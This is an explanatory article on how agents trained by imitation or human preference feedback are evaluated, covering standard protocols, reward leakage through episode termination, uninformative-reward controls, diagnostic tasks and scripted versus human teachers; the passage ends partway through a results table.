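# How agents trained by imitation or by human feedback are evaluated

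## What these agents learn from and what a test of them measures

Imitation learning and learning from human feedback are two ways to train a program to do a task without giving it a numerical measure of success. In imitation learning, the program learns from recordings of someone doing the task. In learning from human feedback, it learns from a person's judgements of its own attempts. Researchers use both methods to train simulated and real robots and programs that play video games. They usually test the trained program by having it attempt the task many times and counting the points it earns under a scoring rule that it never saw during training.

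### Basic terms

Researchers call such a program an agent and describe its task as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. For a simulated robot, the state is the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action is the force to apply at each joint. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end condition or a time limit.

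The task's reward function r gives each step a number, for instance the distance the robot has just covered, and the return is the sum of these numbers over one episode. Starting states vary and chance often enters elsewhere too, so one policy earns different returns in different episodes. What researchers want to know is the expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

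where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, T is the number of steps, and the expectation is an average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. Some papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor, and others write costs to minimise where this formula has rewards to maximise. The idea is the same.

The true reward is the task's own reward function. The name distinguishes it from a learned reward, which several of the methods below build from demonstrations or judgements.

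### Learning from demonstrations

Behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation method, turns the task into a prediction problem. A demonstrator performs the task. (Many papers say "expert", though the demonstrator may be a middling human player or another program.) The recordings yield a dataset D of states paired with the demonstrator's actions. From there the procedure in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is ordinary supervised learning: choose a model, choose a loss function, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make the loss small. A common loss is

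$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

which falls as the policy puts more probability on the actions that the demonstrator took. No reward appears in it.

An imitation policy's mistakes can compound because its own actions determine which states it meets next. One mistake can take it into states that no demonstration covers, where it can make more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound of T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps for a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. At one error per thousand decisions and 100 steps per episode, the bound allows ten mistakes an episode, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. The paper's remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), starts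 by running a cloned policy. The demonstrator then labels the states it visited with the action they would have taken, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. After some rounds, the training data cover the states that the policy actually reaches. If the demonstrator could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the number of extra mistakes grows with T rather than T². However, the demonstrator has to stay available throughout training.

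Adversarial methods need nothing from the demonstrator beyond the original demonstrations, but they need a lot of practice in the environment. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the best-known one, GAIL, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the policy learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward) to produce pairs that the discriminator classes as the demonstrator's. The discriminator's output serves as a reward during training but can't be reused afterwards, because once the imitation is perfect it is 0.5 for every pair, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their variant, AIRL, builds the discriminator around a separate reward term, which researchers can extract and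 use to train a new policy in an environment with different physics. AIRL did about as well as GAIL on ordinary imitation tasks and better when the environment changed.

### Learning from preferences

Some behaviour is easy to recognise and hard to demonstrate, such as the gait of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. For such cases Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare behaviour. Their method runs three processes side by side. The policy acts in the environment and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise a learned reward r̂. Pairs of short clips from its behaviour, one to two seconds long, go to a human teacher, who marks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A supervised learner then refits r̂ to all the comparisons collected so far. The link between rewards and comparisons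 is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise choices. For clips σ¹ and σ², the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

Two clips with equal summed reward each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-reward clip's chance to about 73%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Fitting r̂ means choosing the function whose predicted probabilities best match the teacher's answers. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes later methods that keep this formula and change how the agent uses its data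 and its queries.

The formula also shows why the learned reward is a poor measure of an agent's performance. Adding the same constant to r̂ at every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so a sum of learned rewards has no natural zero. The sum also changes whenever new comparisons arrive.

### Scoring by a reward the agent never saw

Neither family of methods uses the true reward, yet most papers on them report it. Ho and Ermon describe a learner that gets no reinforcement signal, then test it on nine control tasks, each with a true cost function that they used both to train the demonstrators and to score the imitators. Fu and colleagues also trained their demonstrators on the true reward and hid it from the learner, to simulate the position of someone who wants to solve a task without writing a reward for it. The theoretical literature likewise evaluates learners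 on a reward they do not observe. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), for example, defines a learner's shortfall as J(demonstrator) − J(learner), with J computed from that reward.

Outside the benchmarks, there is often no known reward function to hide from the agent. Driving is a standard example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it, as does *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field that adds conversational systems. Many of the environments in which language-model agents work lack verifiable rewards, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). Christiano and colleagues explain what this means for evaluation. When they know the reward function, they use it to score the agent, ideally against an agent trained on that reward. They can only have a human judge the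 behaviour when there is no reward function, which they note is the situation in which their method would be useful. In a benchmark, researchers therefore take a task with a known reward, withhold that reward from the agent, and see how well the method does without it. They hope that a method that does well there will also do well where no reward function exists, but benchmark returns cannot test that assumption.

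Testing how well a policy predicts the actions in held-out demonstrations is not enough to evaluate an agent, because of the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues describe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Eleven demonstrated routes cross a grid towards a goal square, and in each square the learned policy takes the action most common there in the data. In one square that action is "left", and in the square to its left it is "right", so the agent moves back and forth between the two forever. Half of the possible starting squares lead into this loop. Each action agrees with the demonstrations, so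 only running the policy exposes the fault.

Imitation methods can earn very different returns from the same demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ho and Ermon's demonstrator earned a mean return of 3,571 and a random policy earned 14. GAIL earned 3,614 after training on four short demonstrations. Behaviour cloning, which they trained until its error on held-out data stopped falling, earned 51.

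### The default protocol

Gavenski and colleagues reviewed the imitation literature, including 50 papers that propose new methods, and found that all of those papers evaluate their agents in some version of one procedure:

1. Collect demonstrations and train a policy on them.
2. Stop training, so that the policy's parameters stay fixed from here on.
3. Run the policy for N episodes and add up the true reward in each.
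4. Average the N returns. The survey's name for the result is "average episodic reward".
5. Put the return on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 1. The survey's name for this is "performance".
6. Do the same for the competing methods, usually behaviour cloning and something from the new method's own family.

The number of test episodes, N, ranges from 5 to 100 across the literature and is most often 10 or 100. The average return is less reliable when N is small. Papers rarely explain how they chose the seeds, the numbers that fix each episode's random starting state. Gavenski and colleagues found that some papers use the same seed for demonstrations and test episodes, which means the agent can match the demonstrator's return by repeating memorised actions. *Imitation Learning Datasets* (Gavenski, Luck and Rodrigues, 2024) offers a toolkit with fixed test seeds, selected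 so that the first state of a test episode does not occur in the training data.

The listed procedure trains a single policy and does not include retraining from a different random initialisation, although two runs of the same method can produce quite different agents. Ho and Ermon repeated the training seven times, but only on the four of their nine tasks that needed the least computation.

Researchers agree on the procedure but not on the tasks. Gavenski and colleagues counted 66 environments in use. Six of them account for more than 80% of all uses: the simulated bodies Walker-2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated robot arm, and two small classic problems, CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) and MountainCar (rock a car out of a valley). Another 42 appear exactly once. The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the other counts. If the remaining 18 environments appear at least twice each,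 the 60 outside the top six account for at least 78 uses. For those 78 to be less than a fifth of the total, the top six would need to average more than 50 uses each, which is a lot for a survey that includes 50 methods papers. Perhaps the count includes several uses per paper, but either way, use is concentrated in a few environments.

The survey classes five of the six most popular environments as validation environments, which are simple tasks with little variety between episodes. CartPole, for instance, starts every episode with the cart and pole within 0.05 of the same position and speed, so an agent can score well by steering into a familiar state and copying from there. Environments used only once provide no second result for comparison. Even environments with the same name may not be comparable. Of two papers that tested agents in "a maze", one used simple C and S shapes and the other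 used grids of up to ten by ten squares with dead ends.

An invented example shows what each step contributes. A laboratory trains a policy to imitate the gait of a simulated walking robot. The policy predicts 98% of the demonstrator's held-back actions correctly, but the researchers don't yet know whether it can walk. They freeze it and run one episode, which returns 2,900, then run nineteen more. In fifteen of the twenty episodes the robot walks to the time limit and scores about 2,900, and in five it trips early and scores about 900, so the average is 2,400. To make that number meaningful to readers who don't know the task, the researchers report that the demonstrator averages 3,000 and a random policy about 0, which puts the agent at 0.8 on a scale from random to demonstrator. The default protocol stops here. Suppose the laboratory then trains four more policies on the same demonstrations,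 changing only the random seed, and these average 2,700, 600, 2,500 and 2,300. The mean over all five training runs is 2,100, or 0.7 of the demonstrator's score, and one of the five policies can barely walk.

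## Keeping the true reward out of the training task

The default protocol assumes that an agent trains without the true reward. Deleting the reward signal does not guarantee this, because other features of the training task can carry much of the same information. An agent can then earn a high return after learning little from its demonstrator or teacher. The best-documented leak of this kind is the rule that ends an episode.

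### What the end of an episode reveals

CartPole gives one point per step and ends the episode when the pole falls, so longer episodes score higher. MountainCar deducts one point per step and ends the episode when the car reaches the top of the hill, so shorter episodes score higher. Suppose researchers hide these rewards and train an agent on a made-up reward that is the same number c at every step. The return over an episode of T steps is then cT. If c is positive, the agent maximises its return by making the episode last, which in CartPole means balancing the pole. If c is negative, it does best by ending the episode as soon as possible, which in MountainCar means driving to the top. A constant reward with the right sign is therefore enough to learn either task, even though it contains no information about poles or hills.

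*imitation* (2022), the paper that accompanies the open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods of the same name, warns that variable-length episodes have confounded earlier evaluations. When an episode ends can reveal information about the true reward. In their documentation, the library's developers describe learning from this signal as learning a single bit. They argue that an algorithm's ability to do so predicts very little about real-world tasks, which don't usually end so informatively.

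Some adversarial methods have a sign built in. If D(s,a) is the probability that GAIL's discriminator assigns to a pair being the demonstrator's, a common choice of reward is

$$r(s,a)=-\log\bigl(1-D(s,a)\bigr).$$

Since D lies between 0 and 1, this reward is never negative. The learning algorithm counts rewards after the end of an episode as zero, so the agent earns more reward by prolonging the episode, even if its imitation is poor. Another common choice, log D, is never positive and favours ending the episode early. AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. It tends to be negative early in training, because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained policy from the expert, so the agent may learn to end episodes early.

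*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much the positive form of the reward helps by itself on Hopper, where the episode ends when the robot falls. An untrained discriminator output 0.5 for every pair, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from demonstrations. It still reached returns of around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's, and did better than behaviour cloning. The agent may have learned little more than how not to fall. Hopper's true reward includes one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still until the 1,000-step limit would earn about as much.

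The imitation library's developers cite this result as showing that GAIL can reach a third of expert performance without demonstrations. That is correct for Hopper, the only task for which Kostrikov and colleagues report the figure. Ho and Ermon's GAIL agent scored 3,614 on Hopper, while their cloned policy scored 51. Perhaps the first thousand points of that gap needed no demonstrations, but a constant reward does not seem able to explain the rest. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

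The same bias is harmful in tasks that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A different policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives the step from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, because it makes up half of each policy's steps. The step to the goal gets 2/3, because it makes up half of the demonstrator's steps and a quarter of the other policy's. The step back gets 0, because the demonstrator never takes it. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns about 1.78 and the detour about 2.44. The detour earns more because it collects the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice, while the extra discounting reduces the final reward only slightly.

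The same problem occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations.

A negative reward helps agents learn to solve mazes. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) deleted the part of GAIL's training objective that uses demonstrations, so the network gave a negative reward to every observation. Agents trained this way learned to solve several grid and 3D mazes from images, while a version of GAIL that used the demonstrations failed. Dsouza suspects that trying to match the demonstrator interfered with the signal leaked by the negative reward. The experiment used only three seeds, and several constant rewards failed although in theory they should have worked.

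Ending the episode does not always help an agent learn the task. Dsouza's agent did not learn it in a grid where the episode ends both at the goal and in a pool of lava. A negative reward makes falling into the lava attractive, and a positive reward makes the agent avoid the goal.

### Absorbing states and fixed-length episodes

Kostrikov and colleagues remove the bias by giving the end of an episode a learned value instead of an automatic zero. When an episode ends, the agent enters an imaginary "absorbing" state, which it can never leave. The return from the final step becomes

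$$r_{\text{final}}+\gamma\,r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{\text{abs}}+\cdots=r_{\text{final}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{abs}},$$

where r_final is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and r_abs is the reward that the discriminator gives for each step in the absorbing state. An extra number in the observation marks the absorbing state. If the demonstrator's episodes end at a goal, the discriminator can learn to reward ending there. If only the agent's failures end early, it can learn to penalise ending. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations.

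Absorbing states correct the bias, but the discriminator can still learn whether the demonstrator's episodes end early, and in CartPole or MountainCar that is the only information that matters. The developers of the imitation library conclude that the correction only lets different algorithms exploit this leak equally. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction also turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment. Dsouza adds that the extra marker for absorbing states may be hard to combine with image observations.

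The more thorough remedy is to make every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did. A robot that falls after 50 steps then stays in the episode until the time limit, and the agent has to learn from the demonstrations or the teacher that falling is bad. Some tasks, such as HalfCheetah, already work this way. For others, researchers can use seals, the Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications, which adapts common benchmarks to remove episode boundaries and other side channels, such as a visible score. Its CartPole, for instance, never signals that an episode is over and returns no extra information with the observations. In some environments, that extra information includes whether an episode ended by timeout or in success, and learning code can pick this up.

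Fixed-length episodes have drawbacks too. Training tends to take longer because the agent spends part of each episode in states where nothing it does affects the outcome. Another drawback, raised by Dsouza, is that if the agent reaches its goal early, the right action for the remaining steps is unclear.

The developers of the imitation library have built their advice into the software. By default, it stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the preference method of Christiano and colleagues on a task with variable-length episodes. Behaviour cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual steps and so can't exploit episode length. A comparison between GAIL and behaviour cloning on a variable-length task is therefore uneven, since only GAIL can benefit from the information that episode length leaks about the reward.

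Users can switch the check off, and the developers name three situations in which that may be appropriate. Researchers may want to study the bias itself, for example by comparing variable-length and fixed-length versions of a task. Programmers may need to test that an algorithm still runs on variable-length tasks. And sometimes the end of an episode reveals very little of what the agent has to learn, as when a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if the robot falls over. In the Rubik's cube case, the developers ask researchers to disclose the leak prominently.

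### Training on a reward that carries no information

Researchers can check for leaks without knowing where they are by training the same algorithm on a reward that carries no information about the task and seeing whether the true return falls. This replacement reward can be zero, a constant or random numbers. Researchers can also use a misleading reward, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. If the return hardly changes, a high benchmark score is no evidence that a method has learned a good reward. The untrained discriminator on Hopper was a control of this kind.

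The control has been especially revealing in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and never acts in the environment during training. An offline preference method typically fits a reward to a teacher's comparisons of recorded clips, labels all the recorded steps with it, and runs an offline algorithm on the result. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked whether the reward makes any difference in the usual tests. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a popular offline benchmark, and set every reward either to zero or to the dataset's average. They then measured the loss in performance as

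$$\text{degradation}=\frac{\max\bigl(J_{\text{true}}-\max(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}}),\,0\bigr)}{J_{\text{true}}-\min(J_{\text{avg}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}})}\times 100\%.$$

Here J_random is the return of a policy that acts at random, and the others are returns after training on the true, average and zero rewards. A value of 0% means that one of the uninformative baselines did at least as well as training on the true reward. These are some of the results, averaged over three seeds:

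| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept only five of the 17 datasets: two mazes, a traffic simulation, a simulated kitchen and HalfCheetah with random data. With three seeds, it is hard to tell which side of the threshold a borderline case like HalfCheetah falls on, but most of the datasets are not close to it.

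Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms resemble cloning. They can't try an action to see what happens, so they stay close to the actions in the data. The algorithm behind these numbers, advantage-weighted regression, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where D is now the dataset, R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is an estimate of the usual return from that state, and β controls how strongly the policy favours actions that did better than usual. If all rewards are zero, R and V are zero too, every action has a weight of 1, and the formula reduces to the behaviour-cloning objective. On expert data, cloning already produces expert-like actions, so the reward has little to add. A non-zero constant has the same effect if all recordings are equally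 long. If some end early, R depends on their length, and the termination leak returns.

The equal scores on the HalfCheetah expert data are weaker evidence than they look, because they partly reflect an algorithm that did badly with any reward. With the true reward, it earned 4,096 from medium-quality data but only 468 from expert data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using zero, random and negated rewards as well as the true one. On the expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker-2D, all five algorithms reached expert-level performance with the wrong rewards.

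Cloning can't be the whole explanation, because on some Hopper datasets the agents with wrong rewards did better than a cloned policy, and occasionally better than agents with the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism in offline algorithms and the way Hopper data is recorded. Pessimistic algorithms penalise actions that lead to situations outside the data. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to have higher returns. To remain within the data for a long time, an agent has to stay upright, whatever reward it maximises. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate their return, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning on that task.

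Li and colleagues measure this by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between it and the lowest return among the three agents trained on wrong rewards. If the best return is 3,000 and the worst of these agents earns 2,400, the estimate is 3,000/600 = 5. If that agent earns nothing, the estimate is 1. They recommend training on wrong rewards whenever researchers evaluate an offline algorithm, to separate the reward's effect on performance from the data's.

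The two studies got different results on Hopper's "medium-replay" dataset, which mixes recordings from many policies. Shin and colleagues found no degradation there, whereas Li and colleagues found that agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true one. The most likely reason is that they used different algorithms. The control tests a dataset and an algorithm together, so a dataset that passes with one algorithm may fail with another.

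In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) ran the control before testing their own method, which builds ranked lists of clips from a teacher's comparisons. They collected new datasets, mostly from simulated robot-arm tasks, and checked each with the same offline algorithm they would use in the main experiments. In a box-closing task, the algorithm succeeded in 93.4% of episodes with the true reward and in under 1% with zero, random or negated rewards. The results were less clear in other tasks, where an agent with zero reward still opened a drawer in 25.7% of episodes and pushed an object into a hole in 24.7%.

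With 500 comparisons, a standard preference method succeeded in 24.8% of episodes at the pushing task, practically the same as with zero reward. At pressing a button from above, it succeeded in 9.6%, compared with 12.1% with zero reward. Without the zero-reward control, a reader might mistake these results for modest successes. The listwise method reached 49.1% and 67.2% on the same two tasks.

### Small tasks that test one ability each

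Even a benchmark without leaks may not show why a method fails. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built *DERAIL*, a set of tiny tasks for diagnosing failures, each meant to isolate one ability or one common flaw. They compare these tasks to unit tests in programming, which are less realistic than a test of the whole program but quicker to run and better at locating a fault.

| Task | What the agent must do | What it tests | Main result |
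|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a shortcut that costs 100 points half the time | Handling chance | An older method that ignores chance did poorly |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Prolong the episode, or end it | Termination bias | Versions of GAIL had opposite biases |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid when 20 of 22 inputs are noise | Ignoring irrelevant inputs | Cloning was near-optimal |
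| Branching | Make ten correct two-way choices in a row | Exploration | Preference learning struggled |
| Parabola | Trace a randomly chosen curve | Continuous actions | Cloning was close to random |
| LargestSum | Say which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | Many inputs | Cloning matched the demonstrator; most others did not |
| InitShift | Start where no demonstration goes | Changed starting state | Only preference learning succeeded |
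| ProcGoal | Walk to a goal on a large grid | Unseen positions | Cloning matched the demonstrator |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping them | Learning a procedure | Cloning failed |

Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps. In tasks with finitely many states, they calculated the policy's expected return exactly from the action and transition probabilities. In the other tasks, they averaged the return over 1,000 episodes. An exact return has no sampling error, so any difference between seeds comes from training.

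The EarlyTerm tasks show how much a termination leak can distort a comparison. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states or end the episode, and every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the demonstrator when long episodes were better and did worse than random when short ones were. A third did the reverse. A researcher who compared them only on tasks like Hopper could easily mistake this difference in the sign of their learned rewards for a difference in quality. The preference method's results varied widely from seed to seed. Its implementation compared clips of equal length, which all have the same true reward in these tasks, so the learned reward kept its arbitrary initial values.

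In Branching, an agent that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten choices correctly, and a preference method can't learn that the goal is good until the agent has reached it. Freire and colleagues used the suite to test three fixes. One, a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, raised returns on Branching but lowered them on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because the agent then explored too much. Another made the agent act at random a tenth of the time while it collected clips for comparison. This gave the most stable results, with returns similar to or higher than the original method's on every task.

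The experiments used default values for most settings, with no tuning, and supplied as many steps of demonstration as the agent had steps of training. The results therefore apply to particular implementations with plentiful data, and cloning may not do as well on several of the tasks when demonstrations are scarce.

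## Who teaches the agent in a test, and how much

A taught agent's score holds only for the kind of teacher and the amount of teaching used in the test. Changing either can change which of two methods scores higher.

People are slow and expensive teachers, so most tests of preference learning use a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query (a request to compare two clips) by comparing the total true reward in each clip. The agent sees only the answers. Christiano and colleagues compared human and scripted teachers in 2017, and later tests still use parts of their design.

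### The 2017 comparison of people and programs

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, some with 700 answers from people and others with 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Most of the human teachers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per query, so 700 queries would take between 35 minutes and an hour. On two tasks, Reacher (a robot arm) and Cheetah, one of the researchers made the comparisons because time was short.

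With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted answers, they did slightly better than agents that had the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as scripted ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned clearly better from human answers than from scripted ones. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

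Agents needed more teaching in seven Atari video games, where people gave 5,500 answers per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents taught with 3,300 answers from a scripted teacher matched or came close to agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents with a scripted teacher came close to that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never reached it. On most games, agents taught by people did about as well as those with the scripted teacher or slightly worse, and 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

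Two games did not fit this pattern. In Qbert, agents taught by people never got past the first level, perhaps because one- or two-second clips of the game are hard to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agents they taught beat those trained on the true reward with the same algorithm.

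The results from human teachers are weaker evidence than those from scripted teachers. Each human curve shows a single training run, so readers cannot separate the teacher's effect from random variation between runs. The other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and the agent's progress was irregular.

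The contractors also followed written instructions rather than their own preferences. For Hopper, they were to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. The researchers had removed the penalty for large joint forces from the true reward, because a viewer can't see forces. So the experiment mostly measured how well people apply a written rule that resembles the true reward. Applying such a rule is easier than judging behaviour without one.

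### A scripted teacher with human failings

A teacher that never errs is a generous assumption. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, wrote a scripted teacher with adjustable weaknesses. It deals with a query in this order:

1. If neither clip's total true reward reaches a threshold δ_skip, the teacher declines to answer and the query is lost.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the teacher calls the clips equal.
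3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities that favour the better one.
4. With probability ε, it then reverses its answer by mistake.

The probability in the third step is a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra constants:

$$P[\sigma^i\succ\sigma^j]=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)+\exp\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\right)}.$$

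Here H is the number of steps in a clip. The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity it always picks the clip with the higher sum. The constant γ makes the teacher give less weight to earlier steps. The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9 and clips of 50 steps, about two thirds of the weight falls on the last ten.

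Take two clips of three steps each. Clip A earns true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and clip B earns 0, 1 and 2.8, so the totals are 4 and 3.8. A perfect teacher (β infinite, γ = 1, no mistakes, both thresholds zero) chooses A every time. Now set β = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and leave the thresholds at zero. The weighted sums are

$$A:\;0.81\times3+0.9\times1+0=3.33,\qquad B:\;0+0.9\times1+2.8=3.70.$$

The teacher now prefers B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.37)) ≈ 0.59. Mistakes, which flip 10% of its answers, lower the probability that it answers B to 0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1 ≈ 0.57. It therefore answers B more often than not to a query that the perfect teacher always answers with A.

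Lee and colleagues set the thresholds for skipping and for ties at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If that average is 4, the teacher treats clips within 0.4 points of each other as tied. As the agent improves, the thresholds rise, so the teacher skips more of the poor clips it would once have compared.

They made no such adjustment for β, which multiplies rewards in whatever units the task uses. The maximum reward per step is 1 point in Walker-walk, one of their tasks, and 10 in another, where a robot arm presses a button. Clips last 50 steps in Walker-walk and 25 in the button task, so if two clips differ by 1% of the maximum total reward, the difference is 0.5 points in Walker-walk and 2.5 in the button task. A teacher with β = 1 and no other weakness would then pick the better clip 62% of the time in Walker-walk and 92% in the button task. Results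 for this "stochastic" teacher are therefore hard to compare across tasks.

The experiments changed one weakness at a time, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Each condition had ten training runs, scored relative to reinforcement learning on the true reward. The experiments compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without a teacher, so that its early clips show varied behaviour. It also keeps all the agent's past experience and relabels it whenever the learned reward changes.

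PEBBLE performed better than the other algorithm in most conditions, by the widest margin on the robot arm. On the four-legged robot, teachers that skipped queries or declared ties were more useful than the perfect teacher, presumably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model on a difference that doesn't matter. Wrong answers reduced performance the most. Both algorithms often performed poorly when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers or was noisy with β = 1.

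Training the reward model to be 95% confident in each answer instead of 100%, a standard remedy, barely helped. The 95% matches the assumption of Christiano and colleagues that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so the remedy allows for 5% wrong answers, while the mistaken teacher gives 10%.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used MRN (Meta-Reward-Net), a preference method newer than PEBBLE, to train agents to press a button. When 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong, the agents succeeded in 16.0% of attempts, and when 15% were wrong, in 2.3%. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded every time. The comparison has no score for MRN with an error-free teacher, so some of the shortfall at 10% may have other causes. The researchers' own method adds a learned correction to a rough reward written in advance.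 The version that did best at 10% errors succeeded in 98.8% of attempts at that rate but only 46.0% at 15%, so a test at 10% alone would have hidden how much mistakes can affect it.

Reversing answers at random may do more harm than human error at the same rate, because the program is as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one. People probably err mostly on close comparisons, where a wrong answer does less harm. They can also err consistently in one direction, for example by always favouring the livelier clip, and only B-Pref's short-sighted setting imitates that.

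### How well programs stand in for people

The most direct recent comparison comes from Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from only ten answered queries. A neural network pretrained on videos of human activities finds resemblances between those clips and thousands of unlabelled ones, and the method copies the preferences across. An offline algorithm then trains a policy on the resulting reward. Luu and colleagues ran this with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes and with human answers, and also trained the offline algorithm on a reward of zero:

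| Dataset | Scripted teacher | Human teacher | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
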